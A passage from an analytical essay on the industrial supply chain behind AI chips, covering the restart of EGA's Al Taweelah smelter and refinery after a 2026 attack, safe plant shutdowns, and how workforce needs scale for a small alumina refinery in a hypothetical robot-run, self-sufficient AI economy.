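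Gulf News' *EGA restarts Al Taweelah cells after March 28 Iranian attack* describes how crews took out the carbon anodes, cleaned away the bath material and removed the frozen metal, which EGA remelted and sold. The first cell restarted on 26 May, and each cell took about a week to stabilise. EGA had 315 cells running by 27 August, when about 1,000 people were working on the restart, according to Khaleej Times' *EGA restores 25% of Al Taweelah smelter* (2026). WAM's *Emirates Global Aluminium completes 75% of Al Taweelah smelter restoration* (2026) reports that the total reached 631 by 21 October and 987 by 1 December.

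The pace rose from about six cells a day in September and October to nearly nine in November, partly because EGA added equipment and improved its methods. EGA used hot metal from working cells to start others, so the restart became easier as it went on. If 1,000 people worked throughout, each cell took about six months of one person's labour, not counting the two months of preparation. EGA expects full production in the first quarter of 2027. That fits its April estimate, reported by L'Orient Today, that the restart could take up to 12 months.

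#### The refinery recovered sooner

None of the chip materials comes from the aluminium smelter. The alumina refinery on the same site is the kind of plant that yields gallium, and it recovered much faster than the smelter. Argus reported that it started making aluminium hydroxide again on 24 June, less than three months after the attack. By September it was at about 70% of capacity, according to The National's *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%* (2026). The equipment may have recovered more fully than that, because EGA said in August that further increases would depend on supply chains and on where it chose to buy alumina.

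An orderly shutdown causes much less trouble than a sudden loss of power. The Gramercy refinery in Louisiana shut down as Hurricane Ida approached in 2021, which gave operators time to prepare the equipment before the power could fail. Within four days its owners had found no serious damage and planned to restart that week, according to Fastmarkets' *Gramercy alumina refinery in US to restart this week*. A report for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, attributed poor output at an older plant partly to power cuts, because some of the precipitation tanks were difficult to restart afterwards.

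A self-sufficient AI would therefore need control systems that could shut a plant down safely and enough backup power to keep liquor moving and furnaces hot during the shutdown. Air separation plants already have automatic shutdown, but the risk is greater in plants where workers still have to drain a pipe or open a jammed valve to shut down safely. An economy that copied itself from a small base would also have few other plants to rely on if one stopped, whereas EGA kept supplying some customers from stocks abroad and had a second smelter running at full capacity.

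### How many workers a small plant needs

A host plant built only to supply materials for AI chips could be much smaller than today's, but its labour would not shrink in proportion. A control room needs somebody to respond to alarms whether the plant makes 50,000 tonnes a year or 2 million. A small plant also needs someone who can weld, repair electrical equipment and calibrate instruments, even if each job comes up only once a month.

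Chemical engineers often assume that the number of operators rises with only the 0.2 to 0.25 power of capacity. The number of maintenance workers probably depends more on the amount of equipment, so its exponent may be closer to the 0.6 used for construction costs. The table uses these rules to scale Kwinana's 800 workers to a refinery that makes 44,000 to 75,000 tonnes of alumina a year, enough to supply the gallium for 2025's AI processors.

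| If the workforce scaled with | Workers at the small refinery |
|---|---|
| Output | 16 to 27 |
| Output to the power 0.6 | 75 to 105 |
| Output to the power 0.2 to 0.25 | 300 to 410 |

The real number is probably between the figures in the last two rows, or lower. Neither rule is reliable over such a large change in size, and some of Kwinana's employees did office work that machines would not need. The small refinery would need about 50% to 90% fewer workers, but each tonne of alumina would take roughly 4 to 23 times as much labour. The total therefore falls, as the small-source view holds, but much of the organisation remains, as the whole-host view holds.

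A small plant run by people may need a separate welder, electrician and instrument technician because few people master all three trades. If one robot could do all three, the smallest possible crew would depend on how many jobs came up at once, though the plant would still need the tools and spare parts for every trade. Without such versatile robots, a small refinery would need nearly as many kinds of robot as a large one and would use each less.

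Lee's argument about scattered sites also depends on how many hosts the economy keeps. To supply AI processors at the 2025 rate, it might need one small alumina refinery, one copper smelter, one or two zinc smelters, a hafnium plant and a helium field, plus their mines. Adding a platinum mine makes about a dozen sites, not counting the air separation plants, which could stand next to the chip factories. Keeping a permanent robot crew at each site would be much easier than staffing every mine and smelter in the world. The shared-host view implies far more sites, but their metal would also be used to build the robots that ran them.

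Maintenance requires more sites, though. Pirdop's furnace needed 1,500 tonnes of special brick and the acid plant needed new heat exchangers, all from factories elsewhere. A small economy would have to make these too, or store enough to last until it could.
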